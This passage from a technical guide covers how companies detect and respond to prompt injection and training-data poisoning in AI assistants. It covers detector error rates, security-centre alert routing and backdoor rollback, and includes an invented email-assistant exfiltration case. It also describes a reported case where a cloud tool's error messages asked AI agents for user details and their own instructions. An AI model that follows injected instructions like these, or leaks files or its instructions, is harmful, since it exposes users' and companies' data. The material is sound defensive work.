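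A 1% false-positive rate may also be optimistic for a general-purpose language model. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 flagged between 3.8% and 4.8% of harmless web pages. If the company's second check kept 4% of false alerts, 400 false alerts a day would remain. Rates can change with the test conditions. The same recorded version of Claude Sonnet flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one of Yang's tests and 76 in another.

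A detector's miss rate also depends on how a company counts uncertain results. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they did not. Every referral takes an analyst's time, so a detector that often refers cases can appear accurate while leaving most of the difficult work to people.

Small tests are as inconclusive here as they are for backdoor scanners. It would take about 369,000 independent harmless outputs with no false alarms to bring the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate down to one in 100,000. Liu's larger set had 1,533 harmless outputs, so the company would need to use its own past traffic.

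### False alarms across a whole task

Instead of sending alerts to an analyst, the company could have the software stop a task whenever the detector fires. With a false-positive rate of *f* per output, the chance of wrongly stopping a harmless task with *k* outputs is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If false alarms are independent, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per output has an 11% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>) of wrongly stopping a task with twelve outputs. If every task had twelve outputs, the company's agents would handle about 83,000 tasks a day, and the first detector alone would wrongly stop about 9,500 of them. Requiring the second detector to agree would reduce that to about 100.

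Liu's results provide a rough check of the formula. AgentDojo's harmless tasks average 3.5 outputs each. The detector ProtectAI v1 flagged 3.5% of those outputs, so the formula predicts it would stop about 12% of tasks, close to the measured 12.4%. For PIGuard, the formula predicts 70%, compared with about 60% in Liu's test. The measured rate may be lower because PIGuard's false alarms were concentrated in the same tasks, and a task can be stopped only once.

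### Evidence from assembled stacks

Evidence on how complete stacks of detectors perform against prompt injection is thin. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors for agents that use websites. Combining the detectors caught more attacks but slightly increased false positives. Individually, they largely failed on text without explicit instructions and on images with changes too small for people to notice, so a combination may still miss these attacks.

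*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a stack of 34 detectors. The stack caught all 20 attacks in a narrow set designed to get past one of those detectors, but only 22 of 30 reworded injections in long business documents. The 95% confidence intervals are 83% to 100% and 54% to 88%, so the tests were too small to give precise rates. If 34 parallel detectors each had an independent 1% false-positive rate, together they would flag 29% of harmless inputs.

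Measuring each defence separately can also give the wrong overall false-alarm rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven jailbreak defences and estimated from the individual results that it would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts. The complete stack refused 83%. Some components change the prompt before the next one receives it, so the separate results may no longer apply. The test set included prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so ordinary users would probably see fewer. A company should still test the whole stack.

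The clearest figure for production alerts comes from Chen and colleagues, most of whom are affiliated with the AI company Perplexity. The deployed browser agent's classifier flagged 603,000 pages, or roughly 1,560 a day. If analysts spent ten minutes on each, they would need 260 hours a day. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require the total number of pages the agent read, and the researchers have a commercial interest in the subject.

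### Why injection and poisoning layers cannot replace each other

The combination formulas apply only to detectors that check the same items. A text detector examines an email or tool output while the assistant is running, whereas a backdoor scanner examines a finished model, perhaps months earlier. The text detector's 18% miss rate is a share of injected outputs, while a 50% miss rate for the scanner would be a share of backdoored models. Their product, 9%, isn't the miss rate for either kind of attack, because a malicious email never passes through the model scanner.

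To combine the results, the company has to calculate them separately for each type of attack:

share of all attacks caught = Σ *a<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *M<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *a<sub>j</sub>* is the share of attacks that are type *j*, and *M<sub>j</sub>* is the share of those that get past every layer able to detect them. If 90% of attacks were injections and 10% were backdoors, the company would catch 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 79%. Multiplying the miss rates would overstate this as 91%.

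A backdoor attack can leave evidence at several layers: poisoned examples, altered weights, a trigger and perhaps a suspicious tool call. The detection rate at each layer measures something different. If a data filter had an independent 1% chance of flagging each of 250 poisoned documents, it would have a 92% chance of flagging at least one, but a reviewer would still have to recognise that document among the false alarms. To measure the combined detection rate, a tester would have to follow the same attacks from the training data to the tool call.

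The table summarises what each layer can detect:

| Layer | Injected instruction | False fact in a store or memory | Poisoning that changes ordinary answers | Backdoor with a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector on inputs | Yes | Rarely | No | Rarely; the trigger can be an ordinary word |
| Source checks on stores and memory | Only if the text is saved | Yes, if someone verifies the fact | No | No |
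| Rules for tool calls | If it causes a forbidden call | If the fact causes a forbidden call | If it causes a forbidden call | If it causes a forbidden call |
| Training-data screening | Only in conversations reused for training | Only in conversations reused for training | Sometimes | Sometimes; harder with few examples |
| Backdoor scan of the finished model | No | No | Rarely | Yes, for the kinds of backdoor it covers |
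| Fixed test prompts after each update | No | No | Yes, on the subjects tested | Rarely, unless the trigger is known |

A second text detector would mainly improve protection against injected instructions. Tool-call rules cover the most types of attack, but they catch an attack only if it leads to a forbidden call.

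## Getting alerts to the right people in a security operations centre

An alert is useful only if someone who can act on it receives it in time. Software first converts the detector's event to a common format, adds context, merges duplicates and links related events. It then assigns a severity, a queue and a deadline. The result is a case, a record of one suspected incident with a named person responsible for it.

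### From a detector event to a case

Detector events often contain little information. A sample event from Box, a company that stores files for businesses, gives the time, the user, the AI agent and the type of detector. It also records that the detector suspected a prompt injection with medium confidence and that the software allowed the prompt. The session field is empty and the sample contains no prompt text, so an analyst couldn't tell what the prompt said or what the agent did next.

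Suppose a text detector flags an email with medium confidence at 10:14, but the email assistant can still read it. At 10:15 the assistant sends a file to an outside address.

| Step | What the software does | Result for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Common format | Renames the fields to match other security logs | A finding of suspected prompt injection, medium confidence, text reached the model |
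| Context | Looks up the account, its permissions and the application's owner | A finance employee; the assistant can read invoices and send mail outside the company |
| Merging | Combines repeated alerts about the same text | Six alerts about one email become one |
| Correlation | Finds related events in other logs | A file sent to a new outside address at 10:15 |
| Severity | Applies the company's rules | Raised from medium to critical |
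| Queue | Chooses a team | SOC, urgent queue |
| Deadline | Starts a timer when the case opens at 10:16 | An analyst must accept the case by 10:31 |

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is an open standard whose common format lets analysts search alerts from different products with one query. According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, version 1.8.0 added fields for AI systems in March 2026. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, an independent rendering of the 1.9.0 development version, includes a separate class of record for alerts, called detection findings. lmodel's *Class* page for the AI fields lists them in records of API calls, data stores and running processes, but not in detection findings.

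The new fields cover the model, the application, the session and the number of tokens. lmodel's *Class* page for message context lists no field for the text of a prompt or response. A company that uses the standard without changes therefore has to store the text elsewhere and link each alert to the AI activity through a shared identifier.

Translating the values takes as much care as renaming the fields. When a detector detects an attack but doesn't stop it, Box records the action as "ALLOW". AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, which describes alerts from Amazon's cloud security service, uses "NONE" for the same outcome. An analyst could easily think "NONE" means that nothing happened. It is safer to convert both values to one field that records whether the text reached the model.

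The context added to an alert should include the source of the text as well as the user. In its alert for direct injections, AWS identifies the account that called the model and advises checking whether someone has stolen the account's credentials. That makes sense for direct injections, but when the injection arrives in a malicious email, the employee is usually the victim. Some applications also call the model through a single shared account, so they have to add the employee's identity themselves.

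If 40 employees receive the same malicious email, the company needs one case with 40 affected sessions, because 40 separate cases might go to different analysts. Software can recognise duplicate alerts by the hash of the flagged text. To catch copies with small changes, it should also compare senders and destinations and check for similar text. The merged case has to keep a record of what the assistant did next in each session, since it may have sent a file in only one of them.

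Correlation depends on the identifiers in the logs. The session identifier links the email to the outgoing file, and the mail server's log can confirm that the file left. A rule that matches only events within a few minutes of each other would miss an attack through the assistant's memory, where weeks can pass between the email and the action. For those attacks, the software has to follow the link from the memory entry back to its source.

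Some rules also run too rarely for an urgent case. Splunk, which sells a SIEM, has a rule for prompt injection through the Model Context Protocol that is off by default. On its default schedule, it runs once an hour and searches events between 10 and 70 minutes old. If an analyst then has 15 minutes to accept the case, the first response could come 85 minutes after the file left.

### Setting the severity

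Severity should reflect what the attack did or could still do. Confidence, which is how likely the alert is to be real, belongs in a separate field. A company might use these rules for injections:

| Severity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Low | Software blocked the text before the model read it |
| Medium | The model read the text, and complete logs show no harmful action |
| High | The assistant attempted a harmful action and software stopped it, or the logs are too incomplete to tell |
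| Critical | Money or private data left, or the assistant made another harmful change |

The company can raise the severity by one level for an endpoint that can move money. It should be more cautious about lowering the severity because of low confidence. A detector may assign only 40% confidence to an alert about an email, even though another log confirms that a file left afterwards. Confidence is more useful for ordering the medium-severity queue, where most alerts are likely to be false.

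CoSAI's sample playbook for poisoned training data has a fixed severity of 75 and a fixed impact of 60. Fixed scores can help rank types of incident, but a suspicious file that nobody has used gets the same scores as one already used to train a released model.

### Who receives each alert

The deadlines in this table are examples, and a company would set its own:

| Event | Who acts | Who is informed | First response | Reason to escalate |
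|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked direct attempt | No one; software logs and counts it | Application owner, in a weekly total | None | Repeated attempts from one account, or one that gets through |
| Flagged document that the model read, with no later action | SOC | Application owner | Same day | A later action, or the same text in other sessions |
| Flagged document followed by an outbound action | SOC, at once | Application owner; legal team if personal data may have left | 15 minutes | No analyst accepts the case in time |
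| Suspicious entry held in a document store or memory | Owner of the store | SOC | Two working days | An assistant has already used the entry |
| Suspect training dataset | Data owner and model owner | SOC | Two working days, and always before the next training run | Signs of an intrusion, or a released model trained on the data |
| Positive scan of a model | Model owner halts the release; SOC and model owner open a joint case | Data owner and the model's supplier | Same day | The model is already in service |

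Analysts don't need to review each blocked attempt, but a high number of them can be a warning. In Chen and colleagues' tests of a browser agent with a filter, an automated attacker made an average of 17 attempts per task. Twenty blocked attempts against one assistant could therefore come shortly before a successful one that produces no alert. To reveal this pattern, the software should count direct attempts by account and attempts in documents by source.

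The outbound action makes the third case urgent, even if the first alert had a low confidence score. If no one accepts the case within 15 minutes, the software should assign it to a named person on call, because reminders to a shared queue are easy to ignore.

### Why poisoning alerts need other owners and more time

A SOC analyst can usually recognise a suspicious outgoing message, but has little basis for judging 30,000 new training examples. The data owner may know that they came from a new contractor or a change in the collection software. The model owner can compare model versions and knows when the next training run starts. The SOC still needs the alert, because it can check whether an intruder changed the files or took over a contractor's account.

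Investigations of training-data poisoning also take longer. Poisoned examples do nothing until someone trains a model on them, so the company can contain the problem by freezing the dataset and postponing the training run. It then has time to trace where the examples came from, rescan the data or train a small test model. An analyst with a 15-minute deadline would have to close the case without doing any of this.

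The SOC should suspend deletion of access records as soon as the case opens, or evidence of who added the examples may disappear during the investigation.

The model owner and the SOC should open a joint case after a positive model scan, because the scan may be wrong and neither team can determine this alone. The model owner can repeat the scan and look for a harmless explanation, while the SOC checks whether anyone tampered with the weights. Halting the release causes relatively little disruption if the model is not yet in service. If it is, any backdoor could activate at any time, so the case moves to the SOC's urgent queue.

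In CoSAI's sample playbooks, alerts about prompt injection go to the SOC, and alerts about planted memories go to an AI security response team. The playbook for poisoned training data has no step for notifying anyone. A company that adopts it should add a step to notify the data owner, the model owner and the SOC.

### Microsoft Defender's alerts for AI services

Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security service, can raise alerts about AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The service was already generally available in December 2025, according to the Microsoft blog post *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025). Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* still labels its separate set of alerts for AI agents as previews.

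The service uses Prompt Shields, Microsoft's filter for prompt attacks. A "blocked" alert means the filter stopped a direct attempt. A "detected" alert means the filter flagged an attempt but didn't block it, because of the customer's settings or the filter's low confidence. Microsoft rates both as medium, so a company that sorts alerts only by Microsoft's severity would mix stopped attacks with attacks that reached the model.

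| Alert | Microsoft's severity | How a company might adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt blocked | Medium | Lower it for an isolated attempt |
| Direct attempt detected but not blocked | Medium | Raise it if a tool call or data access followed |
| Instructions in invisible characters | High | Check whether the user pasted them without knowing |
| Application gave a user a known phishing link | High | Keep it high and investigate both injection and poisoning |
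| Unusual tool call | Low | Raise it if it followed a detected attempt |
| Attempt to learn the system's instructions or limits (preview) | Low | Raise it if later attempts get through |

An unusual tool call could be the only visible sign that an injection worked. Microsoft's low rating is reasonable for a single anomaly, since ordinary changes in use can also look unusual, but it is too low once the company can link the call to a suspicious document.

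Microsoft says the link in the phishing-link alert came from the application, the model or the data the application can access, so the cause is unclear from the alert alone. The blog post classes the alert as a poisoning attack, but lists altered instructions and unauthorised access among the possible causes. The SOC and the model owner should therefore share the case until they know whether removing the suspect content stops the behaviour.

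Microsoft's pages give different severities for the alert about instructions written in invisible characters. The page by anas_hadidi gives medium, while the reference list gives high. Routing rules should therefore use the alert's identifier and the severity in the event, and the company should recheck the rules after updates.

An optional feature called prompt evidence adds suspicious text from the prompt or response to the alert. Analysts can also view the alerts in Defender XDR, Microsoft's system for combining alerts from different security products. Microsoft's *Overview* of AI threat protection recommends correlating them there to understand the full extent of an attack. For example, an analyst might find that the account behind a direct attempt had signed in from an unfamiliar country an hour earlier.

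These alerts depend on other settings. A 2025 version of Microsoft's *Overview* explains that alerts triggered by prompts rely on Azure OpenAI's content filtering, so a customer that turns off the filter could also lose the alerts. Similarly, AWS's direct-injection alert works only if the customer has set up a separate filter and that filter detects an attack with high confidence. AWS rates this alert as low severity by default, so the same attack could have different severities on the two platforms.

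Some attempts that the filter blocks may not produce an alert. Bansal (2026), in *Defender for Cloud not generating alerts for Azure OpenAI jailbreak attempts*, reported that Prompt Shields had blocked test attacks for several days but no alerts had appeared in Defender. A Microsoft moderator replied that blocked or low-risk activity may not always create one. This is one customer's report, and the thread doesn't establish the cause. Still, a company that wants to count blocked attempts should use the filter's own log.

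Both services also offer limited help with indirect injection. Microsoft has alerts for invisible instructions and for phishing links in the output of an agent's tools, but lists no separate alert for an ordinary visible instruction in a retrieved document. AWS lists an injection alert only for direct attempts. The email assistant's alert would have to come from a detector the company connected itself.

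A company can use test attacks to check that alerts from its filter reach an analyst. A Microsoft workshop triggers a direct attempt, a phishing link and a suspicious client program in a separate test account, then has participants triage and correlate the alerts. The company would still need its own test for a malicious document.

### Dividing the duties

CoSAI assigns responsibilities in a table that companies can adapt. "Accountable" means having the final say, while the person marked "does the work" carries out the task:

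| Task | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Does the work | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate the technical cause | Consulted | Accountable and does the work | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Does the work | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate outside the company | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Does the work |
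| Write the review afterwards | Accountable | Does the work | Consulted | Consulted |

This table has no column for SOC analysts or data owners. If only an AI engineer can take a model offline, an analyst who finds an attack at night has to wake one up. A company could let the analyst disable the assistant's email tool immediately but require the incident commander's approval to shut down the whole model.

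In a second table, CoSAI has the SOC define severity and priority levels but makes product managers accountable for them. It makes sense to involve product managers because they usually know which failures would cause the most damage. But they may also want to avoid interruptions to their product, so it would be sensible to let the SOC raise a severity level without their approval.

Dividing responsibility between the model provider and the customer can leave gaps in detection. Under CoSAI's framework, providers are responsible for securing the servers and for the model's basic robustness and safety training, while customers control the prompts and context, monitor compliance and detect incidents. Customers can't detect an incident if all the evidence is on the provider's servers, as most of it was in the EchoLeak case.

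CoSAI therefore wants contracts to set out the incident duties of cloud providers, model providers and suppliers of the software that connects them. A useful contract would name a security contact, set a response time and list the logs that the provider must share. It should also specify who investigates a suspected backdoor, because most customers can't inspect or retrain the provider's model. Without these terms, the SOC might open a case and find that no outside supplier is obliged to respond.

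### A SIEM combined with a one-class classifier

Alshammari and Alsaleh (2026), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems*, tested a system that sends records from a model gateway to a SIEM. A keyword filter runs first, then four SIEM rules look for patterns within 60 seconds: repeated override phrases, unusual numbers of refusals, sudden increases in tokens, and repeated use of high-risk sources.

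The system also includes a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns only from harmless examples. It draws a boundary around them and flags anything outside. In its standard form, training minimises

½‖*w*‖<sup>2</sup> + (1/(ν*N*)) Σ ξ<sub>*i*</sub> − ρ

subject to *w* · φ(*x<sub>i</sub>*) ≥ ρ − ξ<sub>*i*</sub> and ξ<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0. Here *x<sub>i</sub>* contains seven measurements of one interaction, including its token count, response time and whether the model refused. The function φ transforms these measurements so that a flat boundary, set by *w* and ρ, can enclose a curved region. The penalty ξ<sub>*i*</sub> grows if a harmless example falls outside the boundary. The researchers set ν to 0.05, which allows no more than about 5% of the *N* training examples to do so.

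They trained the classifier on 1,200 harmless interactions with Phi-3 Mini, a small language model. The test used 900 malicious prompts and 200 harmless ones from two public datasets:

| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 486 of 900 (54%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | Not reported |
| With the SIEM rules | 567 of 900 (63%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 4.1 seconds |
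| With the rules and the classifier | 729 of 900 (81%) | 22 of 200 (11%) | 2.3 seconds |

The 14 false positives in the second row follow from the reported precision of 0.976. The classifier caught 162 of the additional attacks and the rules caught 81. The classifier was faster because it can flag a single interaction, whereas some rules can only flag an attack after a pattern appears.

The researchers did not test the system on live traffic or against attackers who adapted to it. More than four fifths of the test prompts were malicious, which is why the complete system's precision was 97%. With so few harmless prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate is about 7% to 16%.

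With a false-positive rate of 11%, a service that receives 10,000 queries a day, nearly all of them harmless, would produce about 1,100 false alerts a day, or 33,000 a month. Alshammari and Alsaleh estimate about 110 a month for a service of that size. At their estimate of 15 minutes per alert, reviewing the false alerts would take about 275 hours a day, compared with their figure of 27.5 hours a month. They expect tuning to reduce the rate to between 5% and 7%, which would still leave at least 500 false alerts a day.

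The study's attack success figures also need caution. The researchers report that the complete system reduced successful attacks to 19%, exactly the share it missed, and the two figures also match in the other two arrangements. They define success by whether the model produced a harmful response, so the figures could match only if every missed attack worked and every detected attack failed. But detection alone doesn't make an attack fail, and some of the classifier's measurements aren't available until the model has responded.

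The routing scheme could also delay the response to a serious attack. The system raises an alert to high severity when a rule and the classifier both flag an interaction, and analysts review medium alerts in a daily batch. Agreement between detectors makes an attack more likely to be real but doesn't show how much damage it did. An injection that only the classifier flags could be rated medium and wait until the next morning, even if it has already leaked a file. The study provides stronger evidence that a SIEM can receive and combine these signals than that a SOC could handle the resulting alerts.

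### When the sender's intent is unclear

Unauthorised instructions can come from legitimate vendors as well as criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents. When a developer used an agent to make ordinary queries about his cloud account, some of the responses included requests for his login name, email address and public IP address, and for the agent's task, operating instructions and available tools.

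Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that the messages were a security measure against suspected automated abuse, and that frequent requests from an agent had triggered them. It said it would use the information only for security. It promised to stop returning such messages as prompts and to use countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use.

The developer found that the responses came over a connection with a valid certificate for the company's own domain. They appeared only when a request carried the tool's exact identifying string. He could trigger them with a single request. The company's explanation about frequent requests doesn't fully account for this, although his earlier heavy use may have left some trace. Another user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had sent the requested information.

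These responses fit the definition of indirect prompt injection, because neither the user nor the agent's operator had authorised the instructions. Alibaba's stated purpose doesn't change that. A SOC should first check whether its own agent sent anything, then apply the same severity rules it would use for an unknown sender. The alert is medium if the agent ignored the request and critical if it sent private data.

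Intent matters more for the next steps. If the source is a known supplier, the company can check the contract, ask for an explanation and demand that the supplier delete the data. Blocking the supplier's domain might interrupt the company's own cloud systems. The case should therefore have separate fields for what happened and the suspected motive, and analysts should be able to leave the motive as "unknown". A list of trusted domains wouldn't have helped here, because the certificate showed only where the response came from.

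Users' intentions can be just as hard to determine. anas_hadidi notes that an innocent person may paste text containing invisible instructions. Automatically suspending the user's account would then punish the person the attacker deceived.

### Hostile text inside the alert

Analysts often need to read the flagged text to judge an alert. If they use an AI assistant for triage, it may read the text too, which gives the injection a second chance to work, this time on a system that might be able to close cases. CoSAI warns about attacks on such tools but still recommends using AI to gather data for the first assessment and to summarise evidence. AWS describes a SOC in which AI agents retrieve response instructions, gather business context and analyse logs.

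Products differ in how much text they pass on. CrowdStrike documents a SIEM record that can contain every message in a conversation, with any redactions applied. Box's sample event contains none of the text, which protects a triage assistant but leaves the analyst without the main evidence. A company can keep the text in restricted storage and put a hash of the text and a link to it in the alert. The analyst's screen should display the text as plain text, with links disabled and invisible characters made visible.

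Tenzir, which makes software for processing security data, gives an example in which a model receives only selected fields from an alert and writes a one-sentence summary. Limiting the fields reduces the risk only if the attacker can't control them, since an email's subject line or a file name can also contain an instruction. Fields that record the time, the account name, the tool name and whether the text reached the model are safer, because the company's own software produces them.

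If a model has to read the hostile text, it can work like the second model in FIDES, with no tools and a fixed list of answers, such as "instruction present" or "no instruction found". Its answer could still be wrong, so that answer alone shouldn't be enough to close a case or lower the case's severity. This limits how much work the assistant can save, since most alerts are false and analysts would like those closed automatically. A reasonable compromise is to let software close an alert when separate logs confirm that the filter blocked the text.

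If an analyst pastes a malicious email into a ticket, the company's internal assistant might later retrieve that ticket when someone asks about a supplier. The ticketing system's contents should therefore stay out of the assistant's document store and out of future training data, and any AI-written summary of the email should carry the email's untrusted label.

The SOC can test these protections by placing a harmless instruction in a test alert, such as one telling the triage assistant to add a particular word to its summary. If the word appears, the assistant is following instructions in the alerts it is supposed to assess.

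## Choosing and carrying out a response

A responder usually has to choose an action before knowing whether an alert is real. A workable rule is to act when the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost of acting:

*pL* > *C*

An action is worth taking when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. *L* is the loss the action would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the action, including the work it interrupts. *p* is the probability that an attack is under way and will cause that loss unless someone stops it.

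Suppose an attack on the email assistant could still cost the company $45,000. Suspending one session wastes about $5 of an employee's time, so it is worth doing if *p* is above 5/45,000, or 0.011%. Taking the whole service offline costs $20,000 in lost work, so it is worth doing only if *p* is above 44%.

*L* excludes losses that have already happened, since suspending a session can't recover a stolen file, and losses that a cheaper action would prevent. If suspending the session would save $43,000 of the $45,000, taking the service offline as well would save at most another $2,000, which wouldn't justify its $20,000 cost even if the attack were certain. The 44% threshold applies only when nothing cheaper would work, for example because the attack is spreading between sessions faster than the SOC can find the affected ones.

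### Which actions can be automatic

A detector's confidence score is a poor estimate of *p*. A better estimate is the precision of past alerts multiplied by the share of real attacks that would have caused the loss. The company's first detector had a precision of about 0.08%. If every real attack would cause a $45,000 loss, the expected loss per alert is $37, and automatically suspending the session is worth its cost. If only one real attack in 100 would succeed, the expected loss is $0.37, and suspension isn't worth its cost. Having a second detector check the first one's alerts raises precision to about 6%. The expected loss is then $27 even if only one real attack in 100 would succeed, so automatic suspension is again worth its cost.

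Errors in estimating *L*, the avoidable loss, matter less for cheap actions. If *L* could be anywhere between $10,000 and $100,000, the threshold for suspending a session stays between 0.005% and 0.05%. The threshold for taking the service offline is 20% if *L* is $100,000, but if *L* is $10,000, the outage would cost more than it could save. Someone who knows the business should decide whether to take the service offline.

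Software can act without approval when the action causes little disruption, affects one session and is easy to undo. A person should approve any action that interrupts many people or is destructive, such as deleting an agent's memory. In the SOC example, the assistant sent a file one minute after the detector flagged the email, so no analyst could have stepped in. In a case like this, the software can pause the session immediately and leave more disruptive actions to the analyst.

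Attackers can abuse automatic responses. If someone sends an obvious injection to 2,000 employees, the software might suspend 2,000 sessions, which would cost the company $10,000 even if the injection never worked. The operator can limit how many sessions the software suspends over the same text, and have it quarantine the text once it reaches the limit.

### Responses to an injection, from least to most disruptive

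The costs in this table are invented, and the thresholds assume that each action would prevent the full $45,000 loss:

| Action | Cost | Pays above | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the content from the context | $1 | 0.002% | Anything the assistant has already written or saved because of it |
| Ask the user to confirm the next action | $2 | 0.004% | Harmful actions that the user approves without reading |
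| Suspend the session | $5 | 0.011% | Other sessions that read the same content |
| Disable one tool for everyone | $450 | 1% | Other tools that can send data |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | $900 | 2% | Access through other accounts |
| Stop the agent | $4,500 | 10% | The stored content, which a restarted agent could read again |

Responders should start with the least disruptive of these actions that would stop the harm they can see, rather than trying each in turn. If the software is still holding a suspicious payment, asking the user may be enough. If a file has already left the system, responders should end the session.

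Many agents have their own account, and revoking that account's credentials works even when the software around the agent is behaving unpredictably. Microsoft's *Create AI Incident Response Playbooks in Sentinel* lists this among the actions that standard security procedures lack, along with isolating the model's endpoint and retrieving the full history of prompts and responses. A temporary access token may keep working until it expires, so responders should check that the agent's calls have stopped.

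A company can also prepare ways to stop part of a system. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends isolating only the component that caused the incident and having a fallback mode that works without document retrieval. With such a mode, the SOC could quarantine a whole document store while employees kept using the assistant for questions that don't need the stored documents.

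Microsoft divides its response into three stages. Responders try to reduce active harm within the first hour, look for related cases over the next 24 hours, and then fix the cause, which can take longer. For an injection, the second stage means finding every other session that read the same content. The SOC can search for these sessions using the hashes and sender details it already uses to merge alerts, and check for memory entries that came from the content. The search should start from the time the content arrived, because the first alert may not have been the first attack. The SOC should first examine sessions that sent something out after reading the content.

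### Keeping evidence while stopping the harm

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft recommends containing the incident first and investigating in parallel. Following CoSAI's advice literally could allow serious damage during the delay, since copying a large model's weights may take hours and an agent can make a payment in a second.

A responder can usually avoid the conflict by first stopping outgoing calls without erasing anything. Suspending a session does this if the software keeps the session's context. Some software discards it, so the company should test this in advance. The responder then copies whatever could disappear soonest, such as the context, the fetched pages and the model's raw output, followed by memory entries, store contents, logs and weights. CoSAI's containment options include resetting an agent's memory and purging its conversation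 history, but the responder should do neither until the copies exist.

A rerun can't replace these copies, because the model may respond differently to the same prompt. Each copy should have a hash and a record of who made it and when, so the company can later show that nobody changed it.

### Responses to poisoned training data

1. Halt releases and any training runs that use the suspect data.
2. Preserve the dataset, its access records and the weights of every version.
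3. Find the first affected version.
4. Roll back to the version before it.
5. Remove the poisoned examples, including copies and conversations that repeat the behaviour.
6. Retrain from weights that predate the poison.
7. Test the new model before release and keep watching it afterwards.

If an affected model is already in service, the company should also restrict its tools at once. For example, a model with a backdoor can't send money on its own if a person has to approve every payment.

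A tester who can reproduce the bad behaviour can find the first affected version without testing every one. If any of 16 versions could be the first, testing the middle one rules out half of them, and repeating this on the remaining versions finds it in four rounds. This assumes that every version after the first affected one also misbehaves. Later training can weaken a backdoor, so the tester should also check the versions on either side of the result.

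Deleting poisoned examples doesn't repair the model, because the weights already contain their effects. In simple training with step size η, the final weights are

*w<sub>T</sub>* = *w*<sub>0</sub> − η Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *g*(*z<sub>t</sub>*, *w<sub>t</sub>*)

where *g* is the gradient for example *z<sub>t</sub>*, given the weights *w<sub>t</sub>* at that step. Deleting a file from storage changes none of these terms. Subtracting the poisoned example's own term wouldn't undo the damage exactly either, since every later gradient depends on weights that the example had already changed. The dependable repair is to return to weights saved before the first poisoned example and train again without it.

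The Japan AI Safety Institute also lists a more limited repair, where developers remove the bad data and retrain only for the affected behaviour. Its summary edition doesn't compare this with full retraining. A company that tries this cheaper repair should test the repaired model as thoroughly as it would a new one.

Rolling back also removes recent improvements, possibly including training that made the model more resistant to injections. Suppose a model approves refunds, and a backdoor could cost the company $500,000. If rolling back to a clean version costs $6,000, rolling back is worthwhile once the probability of a backdoor exceeds 1.2%. If no clean version exists, the company might need $25,000 to retrain and 14 days of manual work at $3,000 a day, a total of $67,000, which raises the threshold to 13.4%. Keeping a trusted older version therefore lets the company act on much weaker evidence.

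If a supplier's original model was poisoned, every version the company has tuned from it may be affected. The company can switch to another model, return to manual work, or continue with restricted tools until the supplier provides a replacement.

### Showing that a repair works

A few clean test runs, in which the attack fails, can show that it works less often than before, but they give little information about how often it still works. Nine clean runs are good evidence that an injection no longer succeeds 30% of the time, but if it still succeeded 5% of the time, there would be a 63% chance of getting nine clean runs. It takes 72 independent clean runs to bring the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate below 5%, and 368 to bring it below 1%. Even a 1% success rate would give an attacker who reaches 1,000 sessions about ten successes.

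Testers should run the attack on both the old version and the repaired one. If it now fails on both, something else has changed, such as a web page the attack needed, and the test doesn't show whether the repair works. Testers should also vary the attack's wording and include ordinary tasks, because an assistant that refuses every request would pass a test made only of attacks.

A fixed rule in the tool layer is easier to check than a change to the model. If the rule holds back every message to an unapproved address, testers can confirm that it covers every route a message could take out of the system, however often the model tries to send one. Microsoft recommends monitoring the system for a period after each stage of a repair, because one round of tests can't cover the variety of real use.

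After trying to remove a backdoor, the team should compare the repaired model with a clean one. A clean model also makes some mistakes, so the repaired model passes if the trigger no longer makes the bad behaviour more common. This test covers only the triggers the team knows about, so the team should also scan the new weights for others.

### An injection from alert to closure

This invented case continues the SOC example, in which the email assistant sent a file to an outside address at 10:15.

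| Time | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 10:16 | Software opens a critical case, suspends the session and blocks the address. | The actions are cheap and easy to undo. |
| 10:24 | An analyst accepts the case, confirms that a customer list has left, and copies the email, context, tool calls and raw output. | Later steps will delete some of this. |
| 10:40 | She disables the assistant's email tool for all staff. | Other sessions may have read the same email. |
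| 11:10 | Her search finds 40 copies of the email, 12 sessions that read one and a second file sent out. One session also saved the outside address in memory. | The detector had flagged only one session. |
| 11:30 | The legal team starts its 72-hour deadline from 10:24. | Both files contain personal data. |
| 13:00 | The analyst removes the emails and the memory entry. | She already has copies. |
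| 15:00 | An engineer adds a rule that holds messages to addresses the user didn't choose, then tests it with a dummy sending function. | The old setup sends the file in 12 of 40 runs. With the rule, the model tries in 11 of 40, and the software holds all 11. |
| 16:30 | The company restores the email tool for one department, and for everyone else the next day. | A gradual return limits the damage if the rule fails. |
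| Day 15 | The incident commander closes the case. | Two weeks of logs contain no similar message that got through. |

The test at 15:00 shows that the model is about as easy to mislead as it was that morning. The repair depends entirely on the rule, so the company has to test the rule again whenever someone adds a new way to send data.

### A poisoning case from alert to closure

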